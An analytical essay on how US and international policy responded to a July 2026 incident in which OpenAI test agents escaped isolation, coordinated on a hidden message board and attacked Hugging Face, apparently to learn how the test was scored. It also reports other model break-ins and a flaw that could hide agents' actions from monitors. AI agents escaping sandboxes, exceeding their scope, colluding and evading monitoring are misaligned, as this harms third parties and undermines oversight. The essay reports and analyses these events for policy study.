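OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. By early December, AI companies had briefly paused some of their training, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Congress had not agreed on a law. The breach plainly alarmed many politicians, but its effect on what they would vote for is harder to judge because an election and a spying scandal followed within four months.

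### The break-ins

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The test used agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Between 11 and 13 July some of these agents got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public on 21 July.

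OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been meant mainly to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

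The test prompted the models to try advanced methods of attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a sceptic can say that the agents only did their assignment too thoroughly. Their coordination is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and hundreds of them attacked a real company together.

More incidents came to light over the following months. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes,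 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The Medicare case and at least some of Anthropic's break-ins happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned about them afterwards. If Anthropic had noticed its first break-in and disclosed it immediately, OpenAI would have had a good reason to check its own tests before July.

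### Pauses, promises and laws

Most of the new responses were voluntary, and most of the binding ones were under way before the breach.

| Date | Response | Binding or voluntary | New or already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | California, New York and Illinois adopt AI safety laws | Binding | Already under way |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if it passes | New |
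| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training aimed at new releases | Voluntary | New |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training | Voluntary | New |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to pace its progress | Voluntary | New |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins an 11-day pause in training its most capable models | Voluntary | New |
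| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Voluntary | Builds on an earlier plan |
| 29 September | President Trump and the heads of six companies sign an accord | Voluntary | New |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies | Backed by legal powers | Already under way |

The dates alone can make the breach seem more influential than it was. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but legislators had settled its text by April 2026. The governor of Illinois had signed the state's AI audit law before July. Reuters confirmed the federal investigation in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026), ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before the disclosure.

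The company pauses are easier to connect to the incidents, and the September pause led to useful repairs. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses, so fixing it also helped people outside OpenAI.

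But outsiders had little way to check the work. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

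In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns but implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

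Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg then signed the White House accord with the heads of Google, Nvidia and xAI. The accord mainly calls for companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called this approach "self-policing".

### Bills that would miss the breach

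Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows how fast legislators can move when they have a bill to introduce. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

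The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Existing laws have much the same gap. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare how these laws define an incident that companies must report. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.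 New York copied California's definition. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' secret message board was deception of this kind, so nobody could be confident that the law required a report. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

Ortega's incident regime has the same gap. These drafters apparently all expected the danger to come from products. Anyone preparing a law for the next incident can now easily correct this.

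The other main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November, so the stricter bill may be harder to pass.

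### An unfinished channel to Beijing

The September agreement between the United States and China has a similar purpose to the 1963 hotline agreement but is much less detailed. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

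By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would justify using it or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has an obvious way to convince the other that it did not order such an attack. LaRoche's example is a good argument for the channel, and the OpenAI break-ins make it less hypothetical than it was a year earlier.

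Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's public account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

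None of this restricts what either country may build. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent also said that American companies need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can want both a hotline and a lead, since a hotline makes a race safer without slowing it. The superpowers set up their own hotline in 1963 while continuing their arms race.

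### What voters said

The public was uneasy about AI after the incidents. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll at the November midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

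Neither figure shows that the breach changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require a poll that asked the same question shortly before July, and a fairly large difference between the two results. If each poll asked 1,000 randomly chosen people, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. Many people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, such as their heavy use of electricity and water. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. A voter angry about a power bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence may support the same candidate, but only the second will care if the candidate drops the safety rules and keeps the cheaper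 electricity.

### The breach against the eight conditions

The eight conditions for a useful warning, published on LessWrong, were meant for imagined events, but they also work for a real one.

The breach counts as likely because it happened. Whether it was timely depends on how fast AI improves and how slowly governments act. If the new Congress passed the Kill Switch Act in the spring of 2027, the department would still have 90 days to write its rules. They might therefore arrive a year after the breach, which is quick for a legislature but slow compared with the release of new models.

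The Hugging Face incident was not very visceral. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 had people queuing for petrol, whereas most people have never used Hugging Face and noticed nothing. Seven hundred programs using a secret message board to coordinate an attack is an alarming image, but only to someone who knows the programs were supposed to be isolated.

The attack took three days. It was sudden for the engineers but much less so for the public. People learned of the attack in mid-July, found out five days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and found out at the end of August how many of them took part.

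Whether it was unexpected depends on the audience. AI safety researchers had predicted such behaviour for years, and security specialists might expect hacking tests to go wrong occasionally. Legislators who thought of AI as a chatbot probably learned the most.

Attribution went far better than the sceptics had predicted. In Holly Elmore's hospital story, investigators find the cause after the public has lost interest. In this case, OpenAI identified its own agents within about a week, and two outside groups looked into what had happened. But this relied on OpenAI keeping records and choosing to publish its findings. METR and Redwood later found a weakness that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors, which is a reason to doubt that the next case will be as clear. A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota the same month is closer to Elmore's story, because it affected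 an essential service and nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part.

There was a backlash, but opinion was divided. Senator Bernie Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development, and modelled it on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Trump, however, said in November that AI was "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it.

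Several bills were available as a response, but they conflicted with one another, and some would not have covered the breach.

The cause of the Hugging Face incident was clear and most people felt no effects, whereas the imagined AI pandemic would shock everyone and leave investigators arguing over the cause. A warning like the Hugging Face incident can persuade officials, who read reports, more easily than it can persuade the public.

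### A scandal that moved faster

Binding rules followed another event that autumn much sooner. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's big customers, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The leaders of both parties in the House said they supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

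The scandal may not have caused all of this, because officials had been investigating Megaspeed for some time. But the episode fits Kingdon's account well. Congress already had several chip bills, the department could act without a vote, and both parties wanted to be tough on China. The Hugging Face breach had none of these advantages. Its obvious remedy was to restrict American companies, which the president opposed.

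For people who want AI restrained, the comparison is discouraging. Chip rules slow Chinese AI, but their supporters mostly want to keep America ahead. The Nvidia hearings may help, since AP reported in early December that they had made calls to regulate AI more urgent. But politicians have limited attention, and much of the oversight Democrats were promising for January concerned chips.

### Is a window open?

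Some advocates think the crisis window is already open. When a reader of the "February 2020" memo said that people needed a plan for when the opportunity came, another asked, "what if it is open now". A third wrote that the time had come because OpenAI had stopped training. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that public interest and new state laws had made her more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year earlier. She saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

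In September, by contrast, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus two months after the breach, with Trump still against regulation. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. If a window opened in November, the election probably did more to open it than the breach did.

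The Democrats' majorities are still too small for them to legislate alone. They have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, which means winning over about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

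Others expect a larger shock first. One reply in the same discussion argued that advocates can probably do more now than most people think, but that a real opening would look like the stock market crash of 1929, the invasion of Poland or Pearl Harbor, and would make governments willing to mobilise on an enormous scale. This standard excludes the financial crisis of 2008 and Covid-19, two of the memo's examples. It also excludes the Cuban missile crisis as an opening for arms control, even though a hotline and a treaty followed it. The standard is much too high for an incident-reporting law, but reasonable for an international halt.

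A larger shock could also push policy in a different direction. Another reader imagined that within a year somebody would release a downloadable model that could carry out complete cyberattacks, and thousands of new hackers would start a wave of ransomware severe enough to cause a recession. This reader didn't know how governments would respond, but someone who replied expected people to demand a ban on downloadable models. Such a ban would deal with misuse but leave the large companies free to build more capable systems, and politicians might come to see AI risk purely as a security problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicted that fatal mistakes with military AI "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out how such errors could lead to war before one happened.

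The evidence that people are becoming habituated is suggestive at best. In July one break-in led to a bill within two days. In October The Straits Times reported in the last sentence of its article that OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings from AI scientists lawmakers would need before they acted. But she was calling for a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so she was not indifferent herself. Legislators in both parties were still writing bills in December. That would be surprising if they had lost interest, and it fits the research suggesting that windows open as experience of a problem builds up.

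A crisis can open a window for one policy but not for another. In late 2026 the window seems to be open for incident reporting and audits, which appear in several bills and have some Republican support. Sanders and Ansari have shown that politicians can now propose a ban on superintelligence without embarrassment, but few of their colleagues seem ready to vote for one.

### What planning gained

Some people who had used the February 2020 memo to plan for a crisis told its author that the planning was "very helpful" in responding to the breach. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand, comes from people who had put time into planning, and doesn't show what they achieved. They may have reached the right officials sooner or just felt less panicked.

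The author also described the breach as smaller than the crisis the memo was written for, so it was closer to a rehearsal. Groups could learn from it by writing down which officials returned their calls in July, which documents those officials asked for and which of those nobody had prepared. A rehearsal can reveal mistakes like the gap in the Kill Switch Act.

In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus is supposed to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what happened and advise Congress. It has no legal powers, but it gives advocates a known group to call. It may also outlast public interest, as the agencies Downs wrote about usually did.

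### Judging a warning after five months

In the historical cases, agreements took different lengths of time to reach. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. Six months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators were deadlocked over inspections, and the test ban treaty was still four months away. The response to the Hugging Face incident has been slower than the response to Chernobyl but no slower than the response to the missile crisis, so the lack of a law by December is weak evidence about whether there will be one.

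It is also too early to isolate the breach's effect, because the midterms, the Nvidia scandal, anger about data centres and the rapid improvement of AI models all pushed politicians to pay attention to AI in the same few months. If a federal law passes in 2027, advocates will probably credit the breach, as writers on arms control have credited the missile crisis.

The wording of a law may be better evidence of the breach's influence than its date. Before July, drafters of reporting rules generally left out incidents that happen while a company is testing an unreleased model. If Congress requires companies to report those too, the breach will be the most likely reason.
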